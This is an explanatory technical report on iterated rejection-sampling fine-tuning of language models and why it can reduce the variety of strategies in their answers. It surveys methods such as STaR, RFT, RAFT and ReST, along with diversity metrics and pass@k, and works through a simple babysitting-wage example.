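# Loss of output diversity under iterated rejection-sampling fine-tuning

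## What is iterated rejection-sampling fine-tuning?

Iterated rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a language model on a filtered set of its own outputs. Developers sample many answers from the model, discard those that fail a quality test, train on the rest, and repeat with the new model. The method is cheap because it needs prompts and a test but few or no new human-written solutions, and it usually raises average accuracy. The model's answers to the same prompt can also become less varied with each round, a side effect called narrowing in this report.

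A school problem from *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2023) illustrates the process. Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting, and yesterday she worked 50 minutes. How much did she earn? The answer is $10. A solver can work out that she earns 20 cents a minute and multiply by 50, convert 50 minutes to 0.8333 of an hour and multiply by 12, or calculate 12 × 50 / 60 in one line. These are three different strategies, where a strategy is the approach an answer takes, as distinct from its wording.

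Suppose a model produces 100 answers to this problem. Of these, 60 work by the minute, 15 use the fraction of an hour, 5 use the single line, and 20 are wrong. A program compares each final number with the correct one and throws out the 20 wrong answers. The 80 accepted samples join those from thousands of other problems in a training set. Training on that set makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. This completes one round, and the next begins with the new model and the same problem.

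The test can accept a solution that contains a mistake, because it checks only the arithmetic and the final number. One solution that Yuan and colleagues accepted for Weng's problem says she earns 20 cents an hour, when she earns 20 cents a minute, but its arithmetic and final number are both right.

### Sampling, temperature and fine-tuning

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt x, it gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability, and the probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on what came before:

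p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

For any given prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, good and bad. Sampling an answer means drawing it from this distribution one token at a time.

Sampling temperature, written T, adjusts the model's next-token probabilities before each token is drawn. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If two possible next tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to about 0.88 and 0.12, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, and it gives the same answer every time for the same prompt.

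Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. It usually minimises cross-entropy, the sum of −log p(y | x) over the pairs of prompt x and answer y in the dataset, by adjusting the weights to make those answers more probable. With unlimited capacity and perfect optimisation, the model would give each answer to a prompt a probability equal to its frequency among that prompt's training answers. If three in four training answers to Weng's problem calculate by the minute, the model would calculate by the minute three times in four. Real training never matches the frequencies exactly, and because all prompts share one set of weights, training on some prompts changes the answers to others.

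### The loop

Let M(0) be the model that supplies the first samples and M(t) the model after t rounds. Round t then consists of these steps:

1. For each prompt x in the training collection, draw K answers from M(t−1) at temperature T.
2. Apply a filter r(x, y) that gives 1 to an answer that passes and 0 to one that fails. The answers with r = 1 are the accepted samples of round t.
3. Assemble a training set from all or some of the accepted samples, with or without those of earlier rounds and with or without human-written answers.
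4. Fine-tune on this set by cross-entropy, starting from M(t−1) or from the original weights. The result is M(t).
5. Go back to the first step with M(t), and stop when performance on held-out problems no longer improves.

This repeated sequence is the loop. Its name comes from rejection sampling in statistics, a technique for drawing from an awkward distribution by drawing from an easier one and discarding some of the draws so that the survivors follow the distribution one wants. Here the survivors follow

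q(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) · p(y | x),

where p is the sampling distribution of M(t−1). In words, the filter sets the probability of every failing answer to zero and scales up all the passing ones by the same factor.

Since r acts as a reward of one or zero, the loop is closely related to reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a model to raise the expected reward of its outputs. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) explains that standard reinforcement learning updates the model continuously and always samples from the latest version, whereas the loop collects all of a round's data from the fixed model left by the previous round and only then trains. Separating data collection from training makes the method easier to run with very large models.

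### From board games to language models

The alternation predates its use on language models. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. A neural network, the apprentice, proposes moves quickly. A tree search, the expert, plays out thousands of continuations to find better moves. The apprentice trains to imitate the expert, the improved apprentice guides the next search, and the cycle repeats.

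This scheme has no filter, because the search itself supplies the improvement, but some of the later design questions already arise in it. The basic version restarted the imitation from scratch each round and discarded the old data, while an online version pooled the data from all rounds. Anthony and colleagues also compared two training targets, the single move that the search selected and the distribution of moves it had explored. The two networks predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the one trained on the distribution was stronger by 50 ± 13 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. The distribution also appealed to them partly because later searches would need sensible estimates for moves that the current expert had not chosen.

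Language-model researchers replaced the search with sampling and filtering. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and a prompt that typically contained ten worked examples. The model wrote one chain of reasoning per problem by greedy decoding, and the researchers kept the chain if its final answer was correct. They fine-tuned the original model on the kept chains, used the fine-tuned model to write new ones, and repeated these steps until performance levelled off.

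In this kind of loop, problems that the model never solves contribute nothing to training. STaR addressed this with a step called rationalization. For each failed problem, the researchers added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, had the model write reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. Zelikman and colleagues also acknowledged that greedy decoding might bias which chains of reasoning the loop explored, a concern that is highly relevant to the loss of output diversity.

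The name rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) comes from Yuan and colleagues, who ran a single round. They first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human-written solutions to the roughly 7,500 school maths problems in GSM8K's training set, then sampled 100 answers per problem at temperature 0.7. They discarded answers with a wrong result or faulty arithmetic and kept one of the remaining answers for each distinct list of equations. Solutions with the same calculations in different words therefore counted as one, but 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 counted as different. When several answers shared a list, they used edit distance to favour wording unlike that of the answers already chosen.

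This removed most of the examples. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA produced an average of 53.3 correct answers per problem but only 5.25 distinct equation lists, and the training set, including human solutions, shrank from about 400,000 examples to about 47,000. The final training started from the pre-trained weights, not from the model that had generated the samples.

Open-ended conversation has no correct answer to check against, so Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used a reward model in *RAFT*. This is a network trained on pairs of responses in which people had marked the one they preferred. They drew K responses to each prompt in a batch and kept the one with the highest predicted reward. They then fine-tuned the current model on the kept responses before taking the next batch.

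Meta used the same best-of-K selection in aligning Llama 2-Chat, its 2023 conversational model. The developers sampled answers from the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained both it and the smaller models on the selected answers. Through the third iteration, they used only samples from the preceding iteration. The model then got worse at some tasks, including writing rhyming verse, so they began to mix in the best samples from all earlier iterations.

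ReST (Reinforced Self-Training), also from 2023, has two steps, Grow and Improve. Grow samples a dataset from the current model and adds it to the original data. Improve fine-tunes on the examples whose reward exceeds a threshold, and may repeat this on the same dataset with a higher threshold each time. *Beyond Human Data* simplified this into ReST-EM, named after expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating a target distribution and fitting a model to it. In ReST-EM the reward is either one or zero, so every threshold between those values selects the same answers. Raising the threshold therefore has no effect, and one Improve step per round is enough.

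The ReST-EM experiments used Google's PaLM 2 models and drew 32 samples per problem for competition mathematics and 64 for programming, all at temperature 0.7. They kept at most ten accepted samples per problem for training, because easy problems would otherwise have dominated the training set. This cap balances the data across problems but doesn't specifically balance the strategies within each problem. If 60 of 80 correct answers use the same strategy, about seven or eight of a random ten should use it too.

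Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, use the older term "expert iteration" for ReST, RAFT and similar methods. The methods are related, but the shared label hides differences that could well affect narrowing. In their own version, the researchers sampled 96 answers per problem from Llama 2 models at temperature 1.0, removed wrong answers and duplicates, added the rest to the data from earlier rounds, and restarted training from the pre-trained weights each round.

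### Four design choices

The methods differ mainly in how they filter samples, which weights they start training from, what they do with earlier data, and what share of the accepted samples they use.

| Method | Checker or judge | Restart or continue | Replace or accumulate data | Accepted samples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Checker: correct answer | Restart from base | Replace | All, but only one draw per problem (plus one hinted retry) |
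| RFT | Checker: correct answer and arithmetic | Pre-trained weights, one round | One round, added to human data | One per distinct equation list |
| RAFT | Judge: reward model | Continue | Replace | Highest-scoring of K |
| ReST | Judge: reward score | Continue | Add to original data | All above a rising threshold |
| ReST-EM | Checker: correct answer or tests | Restart from base | Replace | At most ten per problem |
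| Expert iteration of Havrilla and colleagues | Checker: correct answer | Restart from base | Accumulate | All except duplicates |

A checker verifies an output using a known answer, a test suite or a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs). A judge is a learned model, such as a reward model or a language model that grades answers. Judges make more kinds of mistake than checkers. A checker also gives all correct answers the same mark, whichever of Weng's three strategies they use, while a judge that ranks answers nearly always scores one strategy higher, even if it makes no mistakes. In Dong and colleagues' ideal solution to the RAFT objective, the response with the highest reward has probability one. Taken literally, the goal of RAFT is therefore a single answer per prompt, though in practice a limited K and a limited number of rounds keep the model well short of it. Their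 framework also allows an optional penalty for departing from the initial model.

Restarting from base means fine-tuning the original weights afresh in each round. Zelikman and colleagues did this to avoid overfitting, *Beyond Human Data* gives much the same reason, and Havrilla and colleagues call the reset crucial for the best performance. Restarting prevents changes to the weights from accumulating across rounds. The previous model still influences the new one through the training data it generated, so strategies that had become rare in its output will also be rare in the data.

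If each round's accepted samples replace the earlier ones, the training data comes entirely from the latest model. Accumulating samples across rounds keeps examples of strategies that the latest model seldom produces, but it also means training on some weaker samples.

The choice of which accepted samples to train on can matter as much as the filter. Keeping all of them preserves the proportions in which the model produced them. Keeping one per equation list makes those proportions more even, and keeping only the highest-scoring or the shortest samples shifts them towards one kind of answer.

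### Use in 2025 and 2026

*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) describes RFT as widely used, citing the developers' reports on Qwen3, Kimi and GLM-5, as well as DeepSeek's report for RFT's use as a warm-up before reinforcement learning. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standard method for training agents, which are language models that act through tools over many turns. When the task is to repair software, developers filter the attempts with a set of tests, discarding every attempt whose patch fails.

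A warm-up helps because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and on hard tasks an unprepared model may have almost none. *AgenticOCR* (2026), which describes a system for reading selected parts of documents, says that direct reinforcement learning often fails because rewards are sparse and exploration is unstable. The system's developers first trained their model on filtered samples from Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a stronger model from Google. This is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, rather than the loop, but the filtering works in the same way.

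*Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a report on agents for weather questions, covers filtered fine-tuning alone, reinforcement learning alone, and filtered fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. An attempt passed the filter only if its answer earned full credit from a checker and the agent had called the tool that the question required. The 4-billion-parameter model passed in 31.7 percent of its attempts and the 27-billion-parameter model in 55.0 percent. The developers then kept at most two passing attempts per question for each model, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. These preferences are sensible for an agent that has to be efficient, but they also give a correct, roundabout approach little chance of entering the training set when a direct one is available.

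Other developers place the step later. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model that handles images and text for agents in the physical world, places it between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage generated four answers per query, and filtering left about a million examples. The developers trained the clean pre-training checkpoint on these examples to get the starting point for the second stage. They credit the recipe to DeepSeek. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), on a model for recommendation, places the step after reinforcement learning, to merge the verified outputs of several specialised teacher models into one model.

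Variety is useful in these pipelines because some common reinforcement-learning algorithms compare several answers to the same prompt and learn from the differences in reward. If all the answers follow one strategy and succeed or fail together, the algorithm has no differences to learn from. Gurung and colleagues make this point in criticising the usual practice. They argue that independent samples are often the same strategy in different words, and that filtering for correctness produces training data that over-represents the strategies the model already favours.

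Correct answers may become more alike from round to round, although it is not obvious why a filter that removes only wrong answers should make this worse. In Weng's problem, removing the 20 wrong answers raised the per-minute method's share from 60 percent of all answers to 75 percent, but that method still outnumbered the fraction-of-an-hour method by four to one, as it had before. If every accepted sample enters the training set and training reproduces the frequencies there exactly, M(1) and every later model will keep that ratio, and no correct strategy will gain on any other.

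## How can one tell that a model's outputs have narrowed?

To detect narrowing, researchers sample many answers to each prompt before and after training and measure how much the answers differ. The result depends on which answers they compare and whether they look for differences in wording, meaning, calculations or strategy. Another common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over problems.

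### Which answers to compare

The calculation is simple once someone has sorted the answers by strategy. Among the correct answers to Weng's problem, 75 percent calculate by the minute, 18.75 percent use the fraction of an hour and 6.25 percent use the single line. Entropy condenses such shares into one number:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of strategy i. It is zero when every answer uses the same strategy and highest when all strategies are equally common. Here it is 1.01 bits, roughly what two equally common strategies would give.

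*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses a related measure, the collision probability, which is the chance that two answers drawn independently for the same prompt are the same. It equals Σ pᵢ², and its inverse is an effective number of answers. For Weng's three strategies, the collision probability is 0.60 and the effective number is 1.66. This is lower than the effective number of two based on entropy, because squaring the shares gives rare strategies less weight.

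Both measures can also be computed from the probabilities of whole answers or single tokens, which come directly from the model and need no sorting. But then every rewording counts as a different outcome, so a model that phrases one strategy in fifty ways has high entropy. Lowering the sampling temperature also reduces entropy without changing the weights, so rounds should be compared at the same temperature.

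Pooling correct and incorrect answers can make a gain in accuracy look like a loss of variety. If the 20 wrong answers to Weng's problem count as a fourth category, the original 100 answers have an effective number of 2.35. Removing the wrong answers lowers it to 1.66, although the three correct strategies keep the same proportions relative to one another. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2025) avoids this problem by scoring correct and incorrect answers separately for each problem. Gurung and colleagues include incorrect answers when they assess strategic diversity, because a failed attempt can still follow a different and reasonable strategy.

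Variety across prompts is different from variety among answers to the same prompt. A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt can still look varied if a study pools its answers to a thousand prompts. A model may also begin every answer with the same stock phrase but use different strategies when it answers the same problem repeatedly. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues in which reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced both kinds of variety in summarisation but made no meaningful difference to diversity in instruction following.

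### Wording and meaning

The metrics that need the least compute compare text directly. One is the distinct n-gram score, which divides the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) in a set of answers by the total number of n-grams. Wu and colleagues average this score over n from 1 to 5.

This score falls as answers get longer. Suppose a program draws words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000. A text of 100 words will contain about 95 different ones, for a score of 0.95, while a text of 1,000 words will contain about 632, for a score of 0.63. The same random process produced both texts. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) reports a roughly linear decline with length across several collections of dialogue and social-media text, and proposes dividing the count by its expected value:

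EAD = N / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]).

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses N for the number of different tokens, C for the total number of tokens and V for the vocabulary size. Both random texts would score about 1.

The correction matters because post-training often changes answer length. According to *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback systematically lengthen answers, which makes tuned models look less diverse than they are. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) corrects for length differently, by ranking each text only against others of the same length. It uses 800,000 model-written stories to establish what counts as a high or low score at each length.

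The number of answers also affects measures of diversity based on repeated n-grams. If a model solves a problem in 20 of 50 attempts before training and 40 of 50 afterwards, the correct answers contain about twice as much text and tend to repeat more n-grams, even if their variety is unchanged. Comparing equal numbers of correct answers removes this effect.

Self-BLEU also measures wording. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each answer against all the others and takes the average. A high value means that the answers are alike, so researchers often report one minus Self-BLEU. Both metrics count rewordings of the same statement as variety, such as "Weng earns 20 cents a minute" and "each minute brings her $0.20".

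Embeddings are meant to capture how much answers differ in meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The usual metric is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of answers, where cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. But all solutions to one problem are about the same thing, so their vectors can be close even when their strategies differ. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) gives the distances for 8,986 pairs of solutions to 100 problems, and most of the distances are between 0.00 and 0.04. This narrow range makes it hard to distinguish a new strategy from a small change.

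### Calculations and strategies

For mathematics, Wu and colleagues also extract every equation from a set of answers and divide the number of different equations by the total. The per-minute solution to Weng's problem contains 12 / 60 = 0.2 and 0.2 × 50 = 10, while the fraction-of-an-hour solution contains 50 / 60 = 0.8333 and 12 × 0.8333 = 10. They share no equations, so the metric separates them. But in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) classify distinct equations as a surface measure, because different algebra can carry out the same idea. A change of order also counts as a difference, as it does in Yuan and colleagues' equation lists. The metric may miss differences expressed in words, such as an appeal to symmetry.

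Lee and colleagues instead use a language model as a judge to group correct solutions by strategy, without filtering any out. Solutions belong to different groups if they differ meaningfully in mathematical tools (such as algebra or geometry), problem setup, or viewpoint. In early trials the judge too often separated solutions that differed only in notation or formatting, so they instructed it in the final prompt to group solutions together when in doubt.

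To test the judge, GPT-5.2, the researchers collected human labels for 80 pairs of solutions to 20 competition problems. Two people labelled each pair, and they agreed on 80 percent of the pairs. The judge matched the final human labels on 85 percent of all pairs and differed on only 2 of the 64 where the two people agreed. The labels are less reliable in some areas than in others, since human agreement was 91 percent for intermediate algebra but 67 percent for geometry and for counting and probability.

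With the groups in hand, one can calculate the expected number of different strategies among N correct answers. If the judge has sorted M correct answers into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, the estimate is

cov@N = Σᵢ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term is the chance that a random selection of N answers includes at least one from group i.

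Strategy counts are informative only for problems that have several strategies. Lee and colleagues' selection procedure kept 9 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set, compared with about a third of the MATH training set, a collection of harder competition problems. The other 1,310 may include problems with several strategies, because the procedure also dropped problems whose solutions averaged fewer than 300 tokens, which probably removed many short word problems like Weng's.

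Judges can also compare answers without sorting them. The judge in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) compares two sets of answers and picks the set with more distinct approaches, or declares a tie. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) describes a judge that decides whether two attempts at a program use the same idea.

### Do the cheap metrics track strategy?

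Lee and colleagues tested whether diversity metrics track differences in strategy. First, they had solutions reworded without changing the strategy. Small changes, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, were enough to push two solutions with the same strategy further apart than two with different strategies, on both bigram (two-word) and cosine distance. Second, they built pairs of four-solution sets in which one set contained one more strategy than the other, and recorded how often each metric ranked the more varied set higher. The solutions came from three base models sampled at temperature 1.0. The metrics did well at distinguishing sets with one strategy from sets with two, but much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four.

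A surface metric should therefore detect a collapse to a single strategy, but it could easily miss the loss of one strategy out of four. This is a serious limitation for studying the fine-tuning loop, where strategies may disappear gradually.

By contrast, *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), which introduces the DIVER training method, concludes that its text and equation metrics capture real differences in reasoning, because training methods that scored higher on them also produced answers with lower embedding similarity. However, the comparison used no human labels, and rewording can shift all of these metrics in the same direction. Cosine distance was also the weakest of the three pairwise metrics that Lee and colleagues tested against strategy labels. When they trained a model with DIVER's text-based reward, 80.6 percent of the later gain in textual diversity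 came from greater variation between answers that used the same strategy.

### How pass@k works

The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to find the share of correct answers, p, and calculate 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a limited number of samples, this gives values that are too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) presents an unbiased estimator for a single problem:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

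Here n is the number of answers sampled, c is the number that are correct, and k is the number of attempts allowed. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k answers that contain only wrong ones. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, the fraction is 56/252, so pass@5 is about 0.78, compared with 0.67 from the simpler formula. If fewer than k answers are wrong, every selection includes a correct one and the estimate is 1. The reported score is the average over problems.

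In a hypothetical example, model A solves one problem with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.3. Model B always solves the first and never solves the second.

| | Success rates | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Model B | 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Model B has the higher average accuracy, but extra attempts never help it. For k = 2, pass@2 equals exactly 1 − (1 − m)² − v, where m and v are the mean and variance of the success rate across problems. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports this pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where longer training pushed success rates towards the two extremes. The paper suggests a loss of diversity as one explanation, with the model repeating a particular guess on each problem. Pass@k alone can't establish this, because Model B might solve its one problem in a dozen different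 ways.

Pass@k results depend heavily on the choice of problems and settings. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing gives a pass@8 of 0.90, so *INFUSER* (2026) leaves such tests out of its pass@k analysis. Very easy benchmarks contain few problems near the limit of a model's ability. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which uses 256 samples per problem at temperature 0.6, the base model already reaches a pass@256 of 96.2 percent on MATH-500. Definitions of pass@1 also vary. Wu and colleagues calculate it from a single greedy answer per problem, which can differ from average accuracy over many samples.

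### Reachable problems and remaining methods

Suppose a model solves every problem 60 percent of the time and divides its correct answers equally among five methods. After training, it still succeeds 60 percent of the time but uses only one method. Its pass@k is unchanged for every k, and would have risen if its accuracy had risen. The other metrics fall sharply. If each method has three equations of its own, always in the same form, 50 correct answers contain 150 equations, of which 15 are different before training and 3 afterwards, so the distinct-equation score drops from 0.10 to 0.02. The expected number of methods among 16 correct answers drops from about 4.9 to 1.

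This makes some common readings of pass@k unreliable. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) treats improvement at every k from 1 to 16 as a sign that the model has found a broader set of strategies, but a single strategy that works more often would produce the same result. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning at k = 1, 5 and 10, finds no consistent fall in pass@k, and treats this as evidence against diversity collapse. Its results are good evidence that those models could still solve about as many problems within ten attempts, but they don't show how many methods the models still used.

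Pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve in at least one of k attempts, while the other metrics measure how many different ways it still answers. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same training method and both be right. Lee and colleagues found both results in Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained from its base weights with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, using a reward for correct answers. On olympiad problems at temperature 0.7, pass@32 rose from 60.3 to 64.4 percent. On MATH problems known to have several solutions, at temperature 1.0, the average number of strategies among 16 correct answers fell from 2.30 to 1.79. The fall also appeared in repeat runs with three random seeds and under a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5. Because the two measurements used different problems and temperatures, they don't show that pass@k rose and the number of strategies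 fell on the same problems.

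## Why would removing bad samples narrow the good ones?

Under ideal conditions, it would not. Suppose that the checker never makes a mistake, that the developers draw unlimited samples at temperature 1 and train on every accepted one, and that fine-tuning reproduces the frequencies in the training set exactly. The new model is then exactly the filtered distribution q from the description of the loop, which is the old model p conditioned on being correct. Each correct answer's probability is its old one divided by Z(x), the old model's chance of answering prompt x correctly. For two correct answers a and b, Z(x) cancels, so

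q(a | x) / q(b | x) = p(a | x) / p(b | x).

This is why the filter preserved the four-to-one ratio in Weng's problem. Z is 0.8 there, so every correct answer becomes 1.25 times as probable. In the ideal loop, a second round changes nothing because the new model is always right, so Z is 1.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, treat this distribution as the right target for training. Of all the distributions that never give a wrong answer, it is the closest to the original model in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a distribution q and the original model p, this is the average of ln(q/p) over the answers that q produces. *TailSFT* (2026) adopts the same target. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) arrives at it from reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the current model. With a penalty of weight β, the optimal model multiplies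 the odds of each correct answer against each wrong one by e^(1/β), which is about 7.4 for β = 0.5 and grows without limit as β approaches 0. Wrong answers keep some probability at any positive β, but the odds between correct answers don't change.

The reward does nothing to preserve those odds. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that every model with all its probability on correct answers earns the maximum expected reward, whether it spreads that probability over a hundred answers or repeats one. A yes-or-no filter doesn't change the balance between strategies, but it doesn't restore that balance if something else changes it. The old proportions carry over only through the training data, so each round starts with any error from the previous one.

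Any narrowing among the correct answers must therefore come from a departure from the ideal conditions. Five departures are common even when the filter makes no mistakes. The calculations below use a separate, simple model of each to show how fast it could narrow the correct answers, but they don't predict the course of a real training run.

### Filters that rank answers

RAFT and Llama 2-Chat used best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. For a given prompt, let u be the probability that a single draw from the model scores no higher than some chosen answer. The best of n draws scores no higher than that answer only if all n do, which has probability u^n. If a model learns the distribution of selected answers perfectly and goes through the same selection again, the probability becomes (u^n)^n, or u^(n²), and after t rounds the exponent is n^t. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues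 (2024) show in *BOND* that, in general, t rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to a single round of best-of-n^t from the original model, provided that no two answers tie.

With n = 4, three rounds are equivalent to choosing the best of 64 samples. Half of the model's answers come from the top 16 percent of its original output after one round, and from the top 1.1 percent after three.

Researchers often express this shift as a KL divergence, using the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n. With n^t in place of n, four samples per round give 0.64 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) after one round, 1.84 after two and 3.17 after three. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is an upper bound; earlier papers had treated it as exact. It is nearly exact when every possible answer is so improbable that n draws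 are unlikely to contain the same one twice. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

Weng's problem illustrates how this could affect strategies. We consider only the correct answers, treat each strategy as a single outcome, and assume that a judge always scores the single-line solution highest and the fraction-of-an-hour solution second. Best-of-4 selection raises the single-line solution's share of correct answers from 6 percent to 23 percent in the first round, 64 percent in the second and 98 percent in the third. The true divergence is then 2.67 nats, somewhat below the 3.17 from the formula. The rarest strategy displaces the most common one here because ranking reinforces whatever scores highest, which isn't necessarily what the model already did most.

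Sessa and colleagues also show that best-of-n gives the same result as reinforcement learning in which the reward depends only on an answer's rank and the penalty for departing from the original model has weight 1/(n − 1). The weight is 1/3 for four samples and 1/63 for three rounds of four samples, so repetition removes most of the restraint that a small n seems to provide. Because only rank counts, a judge that consistently scores one strategy slightly higher has the same effect as one that scores it much higher.

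If developers use a checker and choose at random among the correct answers, the odds between strategies don't change. But a fixed rule for breaking ties, such as the preference in *Zephyrus-R1* for fewer turns and shorter responses, turns the checker into a ranking filter, and its effect would compound if the developers repeated it. The effect of a fixed score threshold doesn't compound, because under ideal conditions every answer passes it after the first round, but the rising thresholds in ReST continue to remove answers.

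### Small numbers of accepted samples

Real training sets contain a limited number of accepted samples for each problem. Call that number K, and suppose that the model reproduces the frequencies among those K samples exactly, with no influence from other problems. Two answers from the new model then each copy one of the K samples. With probability 1/K they copy the same one and can't differ. Otherwise they copy two separate samples, which differ in strategy as often as two correct answers from the old model did. If D(t) is the chance that two correct answers from M(t) use different strategies, then on average

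D(t) = (1 − 1/K) · D(t−1).

After five rounds, about 24 percent of D's original value remains with K = 4, and about 59 percent with K = 10. For Weng's problem, D falls from 0.40 to 0.09 with K = 4, or to 0.24 with K = 10.

The decline comes from chance in sampling. A strategy with a share of 0.1 is missing from four accepted samples 66 percent of the time, and from ten samples 35 percent of the time. When it is missing, a model fitted exactly to those samples gives it zero probability, so the strategy never appears in later rounds and cannot be accepted again.

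Population geneticists call this process drift, the random loss of gene variants in small populations, and the equation above also appears in their standard Wright–Fisher model. Drift has no preferred direction, so the average share of the strategy in the example stays at 0.1, as gains on some problems offset losses on others. After enough rounds, it will be the only strategy on about a tenth of such problems and absent from the rest. Answers pooled from thousands of problems could therefore show the same overall mix of strategies in every round while each problem was losing variety.

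STaR keeps at most one chain of reasoning per problem, so K = 1 and the equation predicts that all variety is lost in one round. This prediction is too pessimistic because all problems share one set of weights. A strategy missing from the accepted samples for one problem can survive if accepted samples for similar problems use it, so the effective K is larger than the number of samples kept for any single problem.

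Reinforcement learning can lose strategies more systematically. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* proves this for a simplified model with several equally good strategies and one bad one. Without a penalty for departing from the initial model, and with small enough steps, both GRPO and REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, almost surely end with a single strategy. On average, the REINFORCE update raises a good strategy's log-probability score in proportion to the strategy's current probability times the chance of a wrong answer. For the three methods in Weng's problem, these increases are in the ratio 12 to 3 to 1, so the most common method becomes even more likely relative to the other two. Fine-tuning on unlimited accepted samples would instead multiply all three probabilities by 1.25, leaving their ratios unchanged.

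*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives equations for GRPO in which the correct strategy with the highest initial probability comes to dominate even without sampling noise. A KL penalty changes this outcome. *Weight Ensembling* proves that REINFORCE with such a penalty converges to a model in which the good strategies keep their initial proportions, as they do in the ideal loop. Results about unpenalised reinforcement learning are therefore weak evidence about the loop, even though both use a reward of one or zero. In the loop, small samples cause random losses, but the expected odds don't shift towards the most common good strategy.

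### Sampling below temperature 1

Yuan and colleagues, like the developers of ReST-EM, drew their samples at temperature 0.7. As a simplification, suppose that temperature acts directly on the shares of whole strategies. Each round raises the shares to the power 1/0.7 and rescales them. Training then builds the change into the weights, and the next round applies it again to the result. Three strategies that begin with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 develop as follows:

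| Model | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After one round | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| After two rounds | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| After three rounds | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.005 |

After t rounds, the effect is the same as sampling from the initial model at a temperature of 0.7^t, which is 0.34 for three rounds. In this model the most common strategy always gains probability, so the process is a case of sharpening, in which probability moves towards outputs that were already more likely. Sharpening also makes it more likely that a strategy will be lost by chance. In the third round, only about one draw in 200 uses strategy C, so ten accepted samples include it less than 5 percent of the time.

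*Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates biased sampling with a normal distribution whose mean stays fixed while its variance is multiplied by a factor λ between 0 and 1. Lowering the temperature of a normal distribution from 1 to 0.7 does exactly this, with λ = 0.7. Three such rounds would leave 34 percent of the original variance, and most of the loss would be in rare outputs far from the mean.

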